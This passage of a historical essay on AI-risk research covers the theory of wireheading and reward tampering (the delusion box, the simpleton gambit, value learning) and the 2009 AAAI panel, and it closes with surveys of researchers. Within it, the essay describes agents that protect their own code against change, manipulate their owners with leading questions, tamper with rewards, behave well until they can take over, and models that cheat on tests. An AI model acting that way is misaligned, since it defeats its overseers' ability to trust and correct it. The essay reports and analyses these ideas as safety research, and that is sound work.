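Ring and Orseau also thought a deluded machine could be dangerous. In the second half of the paper, they allowed the world to rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simple case, the reward agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The agent then receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so it behaves the same way as an agent whose only aim is to survive. If it had been built to clean floors,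 it would protect its code instead of cleaning.

The reinforcement-learning agent can also protect itself well, because it needs to fake only its reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to fake their observations, so they can't see danger. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

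### The Simpleton Gambit

In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent would agree to destroy its own intelligence. In their setup, the world can read the agent's code, but only the agent can change it. They introduced the problem with a story in which a Nobel Prize winner you trust completely offers you an operation. It will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone, and it has a small chance of going wrong.

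In the mathematical version, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step if it replaces itself with a simpleton. The reward agent accepts once the probability that the offer is genuine exceeds the same threshold, $1/(2-\bar r)$. The table shows how the agents respond to both temptations.

| Agent | Uses the delusion box? | Accepts the Simpleton Gambit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Yes |
| Goal | Yes | For some goals |
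| Prediction | Yes | Unclear |
| Knowledge | Not consistently | Yes |
| Survival | Only if the world would otherwise change its code | Never |

The knowledge-seeking agent, which behaved well with the box, agrees to become a simpleton if it will encounter complicated new things only afterward. The survival agent refuses because its goal is to preserve its code, and accepting would change that code.

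The agents have little reason to change themselves if nothing in the world can read their code, because an agent with unlimited computing power can imitate any better program without becoming it. But some real machines would be in environments that respond to how they are built. For example, a company might buy only software that it can inspect, and pay more for software that cannot plan.

The paper also showed that the usual definition of an optimal agent fails when an agent can modify itself. That definition compares a learner with an agent that already understands the world and has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton that repeats one action forever, the comparison agent has to do the same on the same first step. The learner then counts as optimal because it never does worse than the comparison agent. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition but found none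 without problems of its own.

### Utility functions about the world

Hibbard thought the box appealed to the first three agents because their utility functions referred to observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gave the example of his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. A film about happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film. He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model.

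One of his examples is simple enough to check by hand. A switch that the agent can see holds its position for four steps, then moves to on or off at random. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right for certain on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so on average it gets

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

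Hibbard's agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it leaves its observations alone because it would otherwise lose track of the real switch and score only 0.5. Ring and Orseau's reward agent lacks this reason to keep its observations accurate, since its score depends only on the signal it receives.

Hibbard acknowledged the limits of his method, which he supported with two examples and no general proof. The designers also have to describe what the agent should care about before it has learned the model in which it must find those things. If the utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy, for example, they need to describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to recognise both. And in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had finished learning would gain nothing from continuing to observe it.

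He proved that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function if it makes changes only for a definite gain and nothing else can read or alter its program. Omohundro and Schmidhuber had already reached similar conclusions.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responded to the worry that the model might be wrong by saying that a wrong model causes much simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but a machine can understand pistols and hair dryers perfectly and still have a poor idea of what its designers meant by "healthy".

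Hutter and his student Tom Everitt later found a gap in Hibbard's method. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they constructed a utility function that refers to the state of the world but gives its highest value to states in which the agent has fixed its own reward at 1. An agent with that function sees the world accurately and deludes itself on purpose. Hibbard told them privately that he had not meant this kind of function. That is fair, but it means designers still have to choose a function that refers to the right things. His method also doesn't fix the error in his 2001 proposal, because an agent with an excellent model of people could still drug them.

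### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, suggested that designers should not have to choose. He argued that any agent that maximises reward will try to take control of the reward, whatever its makers want it to do. His alternative agent starts with many possible utility functions and learns from experience which of them is right. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

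$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and sees, including the future. $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. The agent scores each possible future by every candidate function, giving more weight to those better supported by the evidence in that future.

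The forum essay *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich to either your office or your home. Suppose the drone has two hypotheses. It gives a 70% probability to the utility function that is 1 if the sandwich reaches the office and 0 otherwise, and 30% to the one that is 1 if it reaches your home. Flying straight to the office is worth 0.7, and flying home is worth 0.3. If the drone can ask you first, and the delay costs 0.1 under either hypothesis, asking is worth

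$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

The agent consults its owner because it is unsure what the owner wants, so nobody has to program it to ask. A similar idea became central to Stuart Russell's later work.

The weakness is that the designers still have to supply $P(U \mid h)$. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) showed that some agents that learn their values will try to influence what they learn. Suppose the office is so far away that a sandwich delivered there is worth 0.4, while one delivered home is still worth 1. Ignoring the delay, an honest question is worth $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.58$. If the drone treats every answer as true and can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "home", that question is worth 1. The drone therefore asks the leading question and delivers the sandwich to your home, even though you are at the office.

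A rule could ignore any answer that the drone had arranged, but to write it, the designers would have to define which ways of influencing people count as manipulation, which is about as hard as the original problem. Armstrong's solution was an "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing by steering its values.

### Can intelligence explode?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) started from an argument, based on Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, that once machines do the research, each doubling of computing speed will take half as long as the last, so speed would become infinite within about four years. Hutter accepted that something like this could happen until it reached physical limits. He thought it was most likely to be prevented by people losing interest, though he didn't think that very likely. But he argued that an explosion of speed might not be an explosion of intelligence.

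He asked who would notice if faster computers equally sped up a society of intelligent programs and the simulated world they live in. The programs would notice only that the real world outside seemed to slow down. People outside would see the programs speed up until nobody could follow them. Human observers might not even recognise that the programs were intelligent, because efficient programs compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise.

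Hutter then asked whether intelligence has a maximum. It does on the measure he had devised with Shane Legg, because no agent can beat AIXI. But a maximum doesn't settle whether intelligence can explode, because that depends on the scale. If a perfect chess program has an intelligence of $I = 1$ and real programs get ever closer to 1, there is no explosion. If intelligence is measured by $1/(1-I)$ instead, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a leap from 100 to 1,000. Hutter found the first scale more natural for chess, but added that even a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive.

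A maximum level of intelligence would be reassuring only if humans were already close to it. Hutter doubted that they were, though he could not rule it out. The difference between speed and intelligence matters less for safety than for philosophy, because a machine that thinks no better than a good engineer, but 1,000 times as fast, would do a century of thinking in about five weeks.

Hutter was more definite about what would happen to people. He thought they could watch from a safe distance if the programs used a fixed amount of matter increasingly efficiently. But if the programs kept turning more matter into computers, they would compete with people for resources, and people could probably only flee for a while. He expected that "ultimately we will lose control" of the programs' goals, because programs that seek resources would spread at the expense of the rest. This argument is close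 to Hans Moravec's argument from competition. It assumes many independent programs, and Hutter allowed that a single program or a tightly governed society might be more peaceful.

He also expected people to value life less once anyone could copy it, and predicted that governments would stop paying his salary when a digital version of him could do the same research for almost nothing. He deliberately did not discuss whether any of this was desirable.

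The paper also lists questions about AIXI that mathematicians might answer, with Hutter's guesses. He thought AIXI would probably not "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward, because doing so would lead to death and end its rewards. Hutter made the same guess in his other 2012 paper, on the first decade of universal AI, but referred readers to Ring and Orseau. Their delusion box has no side effects, so an agent that can protect itself has no reason to avoid using it.

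### Unlimited computing and an agent outside the world

Nobody can run these ideal agents. Orseau and Ring's agents depend on an oracle that finishes an infinite calculation in an instant. Orseau and Ring argued that these agents are useful for studying the limits of real ones because only agents with such an oracle can be sure of finding the best strategy. They labelled most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because they did not have full proofs. Hibbard's method can run on a finite computer, but he thought that even approximations of AIXI needed too much computing for practical use.

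Negative results about idealised agents apply to real agents better than positive ones do. If an agent with perfect learning and unlimited time chooses the delusion box, then making a real reward-seeking agent more intelligent won't remove its incentive to do the same. But a proof that an ideal agent behaves well is little evidence that a real one will, since a real agent may have a poor model of the world or make mistakes. Real agents may also never find the box, so the negative results can't be used to predict when problems will occur.

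The assumption that an agent is separate from its environment bothered critics at least as much. AIXI does its calculations outside the world it acts on, so it cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil will crush the computer it runs on. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of Yudkowsky's institute suggested that a reward-seeking agent of this kind might never become superintelligent, because it could not protect or improve hardware missing from its model of the world.

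The forum essay *Failures of an embodied AIXI* makes a similar case against AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. If engineers connected its output to its own source code, it would no longer be AIXItl after the first change it made to that code. One reader agreed that it would probably replace itself with something useless, but thought any agent that began with no detailed knowledge of the world would have this problem.

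Ring and Orseau had criticised the separation themselves, but their two papers of 2011 only partly removed it. They went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where they defined intelligence for an agent that the world itself computes, so the agent needs time and space like anything else. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), they let the world alter the agent's memories and found that in some environments only an agent that acts partly at random can do as well as possible.

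Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on this work. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that, much like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, change themselves only after proving the change safe. They found that trusting its successors' proofs too readily can lead an agent to contradict itself and approve terrible changes, while trusting them too little prevents it from approving even obviously good ones.

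### From the delusion box to reward tampering

Ring and Orseau's two papers and Dewey's paper appeared at the fourth conference on AGI, a small meeting held at Google's headquarters in August 2011. According to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), the organisers accepted only 28 of 103 submissions as full papers, including both of Ring and Orseau's, and another 26, including Dewey's, as short papers. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis were on the programme committee. Ring and Orseau won a prize named after Solomonoff.

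The subject reached mainstream machine learning five years later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, warned that an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. It might also coerce or harm a person who hands out its rewards. By then, learning programs were exploiting bugs in video games to win.

Orseau joined DeepMind, and in 2017 he, Legg, Everitt and others published a set of small test games called AI Safety Gridworlds. In one game, an agent gets rewards for watering tomatoes but can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. The bucket is a delusion box that an ordinary program can find. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses these games to test language models.

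Hutter and his students continued this work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, distinguishes an agent that changes the program that calculates its reward from one that influences the people who train that program. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI that should have no reason to seek power. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and its task ends when the operator opens the door, so nothing it does to the outside world can raise its reward. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually learns this and does at least as well as a human mentor. It might still do harm before it learns.

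Michael Cohen also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose first author is Yoshua Bengio. It describes an agent that realises it could get maximum reward forever if nobody could stop it. The agent behaves well until it has a workable plan to take over, because people would shut it down if they caught it tampering. This is Ring and Orseau's survival result applied to an agent whose survival is threatened by people.

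Language models of 2025 and 2026 also cheat for reward, though so far more crudely. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models cheated on some of its programming tasks. In one case, a model was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and submitted the answer that the scoring software had already computed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to commit sabotage and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

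These models probably did not calculate the odds that a delusion box exists. Training rewarded high scores, and cheating sometimes produced them. The models mostly exploited a badly guarded test, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent takes control of everything it observes. For now, people can catch much of this cheating by reading the model's work. That gets harder if the model also learns to influence the people or programs that check it. Hutter had raised this possibility when he wrote that AIXI might threaten its teacher.

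## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 conclude about long-term risk?

In 2009, a panel of prominent AI researchers met to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and on the whole they doubted it. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had convened the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

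### The members and the meeting at Asilomar

AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Oren Etzioni, who later argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. The panel did not include Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Shane Legg or Steve Omohundro, who had recently made the case for worry that the panelists discussed.

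AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to fears about loss of control, and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. It cited I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge on the "singularity", his term for the upheaval that would follow. The members divided into three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and control. Milind Tambe's group covered disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law.

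After several months of email and phone calls, 19 panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, after pausing some of their own experiments, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

Horvitz and Selman hoped to write something as clear and useful as the biologists' report, but they did not think AI was in a similar position. The biologists had to deal urgently with a technique that already worked, while AI researchers were often disappointed by their own progress.

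### What reasons did the panelists have?

The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009), described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

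In their report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they didn't explain which step of Good's argument the panelists rejected. They also gave no probabilities or dates, although AAAI had asked about timing. They mostly attributed the worry to the public, futurists and science fiction. The source of a worry is a poor reason to reject it, and their attribution was incomplete, since scientists such as Good and Omohundro had also raised the worry.

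The remark about disappointing progress is the closest thing to an argument. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panelists saw "no high urgency for immediate action" and felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. In 2005, he wrote, Thrun's robot car Stanley had driven around "blind". Planning and reasoning programs had long relied on some other source for a description of their surroundings, and machine perception could now provide one.

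This suggests that the panelists' comfort depended largely on how slowly the field was moving. Slow progress is a good reason to expect a danger later, but it doesn't show whether people could control a very capable machine once they had one. The slow pace also turned out to be a bad guide to future progress. Selman noted that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had lacked computing power and data. He counted this as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware was the obstacle.

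Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. This was sensible, but it makes the panel's confidence harder to understand, because it is difficult to judge how likely something is before agreeing on what it is. A reader of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog ran into the same difficulty that summer when he tried to prove that no machine can build a more intelligent one. He reasoned that if machine A can build machine B, A can also simulate B, so B can do nothing that A can't. Then he noticed that this ignores speed. A person counting one number a second would need almost 32 years to reach a billion, which a computer does in moments. He concluded that he could prove an ever-improving series of machines either possible or impossible, depending on what he counted as an ability.

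### The problems the panel preferred

The panelists were much more specific about nearer problems. They wanted research on protecting privacy and on passing control smoothly between a person and an automatic system. They also wanted machines that could explain their "reasoning, goals, and uncertainties". Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did serious damage that nobody had foreseen, for instance when choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about their users but feel nothing.

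The panelists' concern about crime has aged especially well. They imagined malicious software that would study a person or company for a long time and then secretly do something expensive. As far as Horvitz and Selman knew, nobody had tried this, but the panelists wanted researchers to work on defences before evidence of such crimes appeared. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, where the harm could be far greater and much harder to undo. The panelists could reply that they saw a clear route from existing software to intelligent malware and no comparable route to superintelligence, but if that was why they treated the two risks differently, they should have said so.

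For the longer term, the panelists recommended research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Omohundro wanted much the same thing, but because he feared what self-improving machines would do. A machine is safer if it can explain its goals and a person can take back control of it, whether or not anyone expects an intelligence explosion. The panel's practical advice was therefore more useful to people who feared superintelligence than its conclusion suggests.

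### How the press told it

Horvitz and Selman first presented the findings to colleagues on 15 July 2009, at an AI conference in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009), lists six other speakers from the panel, including two of its three group leaders, Tambe and Waltz. It does not list the third, McAllester, who was responsible for the question of control.

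Eleven days later, John Markoff's story about the panel appeared on the front page of *The New York Times* under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists and considered them reasonable people, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Other outlets went further. In *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*, Gizmodo asked whether people should be quaking in their boots over dangerous AI and answered that "a growing number of scientists say yes".

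The interim report, published a few weeks later in August, supports neither the headline nor Gizmodo's answer. AAAI had asked the panelists to discuss whether machines might escape control, and they did, but most were not worried about it. The newspaper coverage in July gave the impression that the experts were alarmed, while the report gave the impression that they had looked into the matter and found little cause for concern. Readers of either would not have learned that the leader of the relevant group disagreed with the majority.

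### David McAllester's view

McAllester told Fortnow that the singularity "will definitely happen eventually" and could come within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was what he called "operational sentience", when people could easily talk to a computer. They would notice it when automated help lines became helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better one. He thought machines would need the second to do everything people can do. Fortnow disagreed with all of this because he believed people are more than computers and think in ways no machine ever will.

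In November 2009 McAllester told the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review* that the chance of a singularity was 10% within 25 years and 90% within 75. He called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

These figures fit the panel's conclusion better than they first seem to if "low likelihood" referred to the next couple of decades, since 10% is fairly low. But 10% is still worrying for something incredibly dangerous, and the 90% is hard to reconcile with any scepticism. The chairs hid this difference by writing "overall". In 2015 McAllester told *The New Yorker* that he would not claim to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years, saying, "That feels like hubris to me."

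In a 2014 blog post, he predicted that within about a decade machines would hold compelling conversations about everyday events, well before they could program themselves. He was hopeful about the time between these two milestones, when researchers could use the fairly harmless conversational machines to test ways of giving AI a safe purpose. Chatbots arrived when he predicted, but the gap between the milestones has been less distinct than he expected, because the same language models that chat with people also write computer programs, including software used to develop their successors.

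McAllester's own proposal for a safe purpose is the "advobot", a personal advocate whose basic goal is to fulfil one person's requests "within the law". In his talk *The MathZero Project* (McAllester, 2023), he suggested that the law should allow AGI only in this form. Everyone would have an advobot and be morally responsible for what it did, and society could restrain all of them at once by changing the law. Like Moravec's law-abiding robot companies, advobots might look for creative interpretations of the law, and legislators would have to close loopholes faster than millions of very capable advocates could find them.

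McAllester pointed out a more basic difficulty himself. Language models learn to imitate people, and people don't have one clear goal or always do as they are told. A model that seems cooperative might be imitating someone who only pretends to cooperate, and he thought that once it revealed this, it would stay deceptive. If every reply carried a 1% chance of such a switch, the chance over 100 replies would be

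$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real conversations with chatbots go wrong far less often than that, so the chance per reply must be much smaller or the effect less permanent than he feared. His remedy was to build the goal permanently into the machine's processor and keep its beliefs in a memory that people could read and edit.

### Critics outside the panel

Bill Hibbard, who had once proposed building machines to love all humans, thought the panel was soothing people who ought to be preparing. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he wrote that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He expected them to learn language from huge amounts of text and then connect it with what they sensed. He predicted that anyone who told such a machine it didn't understand language would lose the argument.

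But Hibbard largely accepted the panel's view on control and worried instead about who would own the machines. Dictators could have robot armies, and many workers would lose their jobs. If intelligence depended on how large a brain a person could afford, and wealth depended on intelligence, nobody born poor could ever catch up. The complaint was fair, because the panel's report has very little about ownership. It is also compatible with the tool view.

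In 2012, Amnon Eden and his co-editors reprinted the panel's interim report in their collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. The final report had still not appeared, and AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report and some slides. In a reply printed with Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel challenged the panel's reasoning, arguing that its outlook reflected the field's frustration at having waited so long for a breakthrough. He wrote that one might still come fairly soon and gave deep learning as an example of promising work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were possible and ask how long people could steer them. Dismissing the possibility, he wrote, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Also in 2012, a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest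 by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the method.

Vinge was quite content, though he might have been expected to object more strongly. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, and considered this and continued discussion the most important ways to get a good outcome. He thought "no one need cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join in for happy reasons. This assumes that people who come to AI for happy reasons will also work on its dangers, but most researchers in 2012 did not work on them.

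### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought the panel had raised too many questions for one meeting to settle. Early in 2014 he asked Stanford University to host a century-long study of AI's effects on society, with a new panel reporting every five years. Stanford agreed that June and announced the study in December. Alan Mackworth, a member of the 2008 panel, joined the study's seven-person standing committee, according to UBC's *Computer science professor helps launch 100-year study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

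Horvitz's founding memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), listed 18 topics, including loss of control. Under that topic he asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might come about, and what research would make it less likely, all questions the interim report had passed over. He still leaned towards reassurance, writing that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and under another topic he worried that fear might slow or stop valuable research. He also expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns people had raised. That is plausible for ordinary accidents but much less so for extinction, where even a small probability means an enormous number of expected deaths.

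Horvitz kept to this position as public concern grew. In October 2015 he and Thomas Dietterich, another former panelist and by then AAAI's president, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in the magazine of the main American computing society. In a passage quoted in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, they wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "even if we judge the risks to be very small". In 2009 the panel had instead treated the small likelihood mainly as something to explain to the public.

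Through the panel, the field's main society seriously considered the concern for the first time, almost forty years after Good had called for an association to study it. The research agenda for the open letter of January 2015 cited the panel as a forerunner, which made the agenda's proposals look less like a break with the profession. But the panelists didn't publish reasons for their conclusion that anyone could check, and for several years a researcher who wanted to ignore the subject could point out that 25 experts had already considered it.

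Selman's view had moved further than Horvitz's. In his slides he wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but did not agree on what to do. He thought they might accept a ban on autonomous killer drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically. For AI, Selman preferred built-in safeguards, either mathematical limits on what a system could do or separate AI programs to monitor it while it ran.

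## How many AI researchers shared the worry, and why did most not?

Nobody knows exactly how many AI researchers before 2015 feared losing control of intelligent machines. The surveys were small and mostly reached people with a special interest in the subject. They suggest leading researchers thought a catastrophe unlikely but not negligible. That fits the AAAI panel's scepticism better than it fits the "overall comfort" some of its members wanted to convey to the public.

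### The polls of 1972, 2006 and 2009

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when human-level machines would arrive, and about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered the question about risk called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie didn't report how many people skipped that question, and those who found it silly were probably the most likely to skip it. Even so, more researchers seem to have shared Edward Fredkin's worry in the 1970s than he thought.

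In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the meeting that launched the field. Bradbury wrote in *It's a no-brainer* that the verdict was that developers still had far to go. The organisers asked people to vote on when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

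This vote probably makes the field look more dismissive than it was. On the same day, 110 people voted on when scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of these, 46% expected it within 50 years and only 14% said never. Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some voters thought the first question was partly about consciousness, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*.

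He also thought that many of the voters were students. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described them as handpicked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI. Nobody published a response rate, but only 89 people voted on another question that day, so at least 34 of the 123 skipped that question. The published results include nothing about danger.

Goertzel and his co-authors surveyed 21 people at the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009, a few weeks after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar. The respondents included six doctoral students and a patent attorney, and all but four were doing AI research. The response rate is unknown. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to pass for a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend such a conference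 probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do.

The 21 also estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four put it above 60% in all three cases. Most of the others thought it depended on the builder, and several worried less about the machine than about people misusing it, a worry compatible with the tool view. The choice of conference could have biased these answers either way. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to think about its dangers, but people who consider it very dangerous are less likely to spend their careers trying to build it. The respondents also gave their names, which may have made some of them more cautious.

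James Barrat and Ben Goertzel surveyed 60 people at the 2011 AGI conference, and about 85% thought AGI would benefit humanity, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018). Some of that 85% may still have thought the risk was serious, since someone who expected a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of extinction could have given the same answer.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–2013

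The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by asking for probabilities. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

They invited about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. The table shows each group's median date for a 50% chance of such machines and the average probabilities of the two worst outcomes.

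| Group | Responses | Even chance by | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
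| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream than the full sample. They gave a 21% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome and 60% to the two good outcomes. Müller and Bostrom's own summary was that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but 42% of the responses came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees were the most worried about an existential catastrophe.

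Even an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is high, but this figure is an average, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 authors were worried. If four of them had said 50% and the other 25 had said 1%, the average would have been about 8%. Answers to such questions are often this uneven. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 16.2% but the median was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

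The other difficulty is selection bias. The invitation told people that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted those who took the idea seriously. The conference attendees also knew the organisers. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the AAAI panel, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

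Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no sign that people who stayed silent expected the machines later, but three people are far too few to settle it, and the comparison covered only dates. One can at least work out how much the silence could matter. If all 71 of the most-cited authors who didn't answer would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, the average for the hundred would fall to

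$$\frac{29 \times 8\% + 71 \times 0\%}{100} \approx 2.3\%$$

Few engineers would accept a 2% chance that a bridge will collapse, so even this very sceptical reading leaves a case for safety research. The list of authors also skewed towards older researchers, because it was based on citations from all years. Older researchers had seen more forecasts fail, and fewer of them worked on the neural networks that were about to dominate the field.

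In a much larger survey from the summer of 2024, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 4,260 responses, which came from about 4% of the people invited. This doesn't contradict Müller and Bostrom's results, because someone can see an 8% chance of catastrophe in 2060 and still worry more about misinformation now. Researchers still express more concern when asked about probability. In the 2023 survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

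### What researchers told Kruel

The surveys collected numbers but few reasons. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel asked for both in interviews with 37 experts, by AI Impacts' count.

Michael Littman, who worked on reinforcement learning at Rutgers University, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small quantity. He wrote that if society collapsed, it would be because people were being stupid, "not because machines are being smart". He was more afraid of physics experiments and engineered diseases.

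Littman's main reason was that intelligence depends on trying things out in the world and seeing what works. He therefore thought a machine could not become far more intelligent just by examining itself, and he gave a 1% chance that a human-level machine would become superhuman within five years. This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion that takes hours, since many experiments are slow. It is less convincing over five years, because a machine can test changes to a learning program at computer speed, and thousands of copies can run tests at once. One of Kruel's readers pointed out that a machine that was very good at physics and engineering could be dangerous even if it lacked most of what people mean by intelligence.

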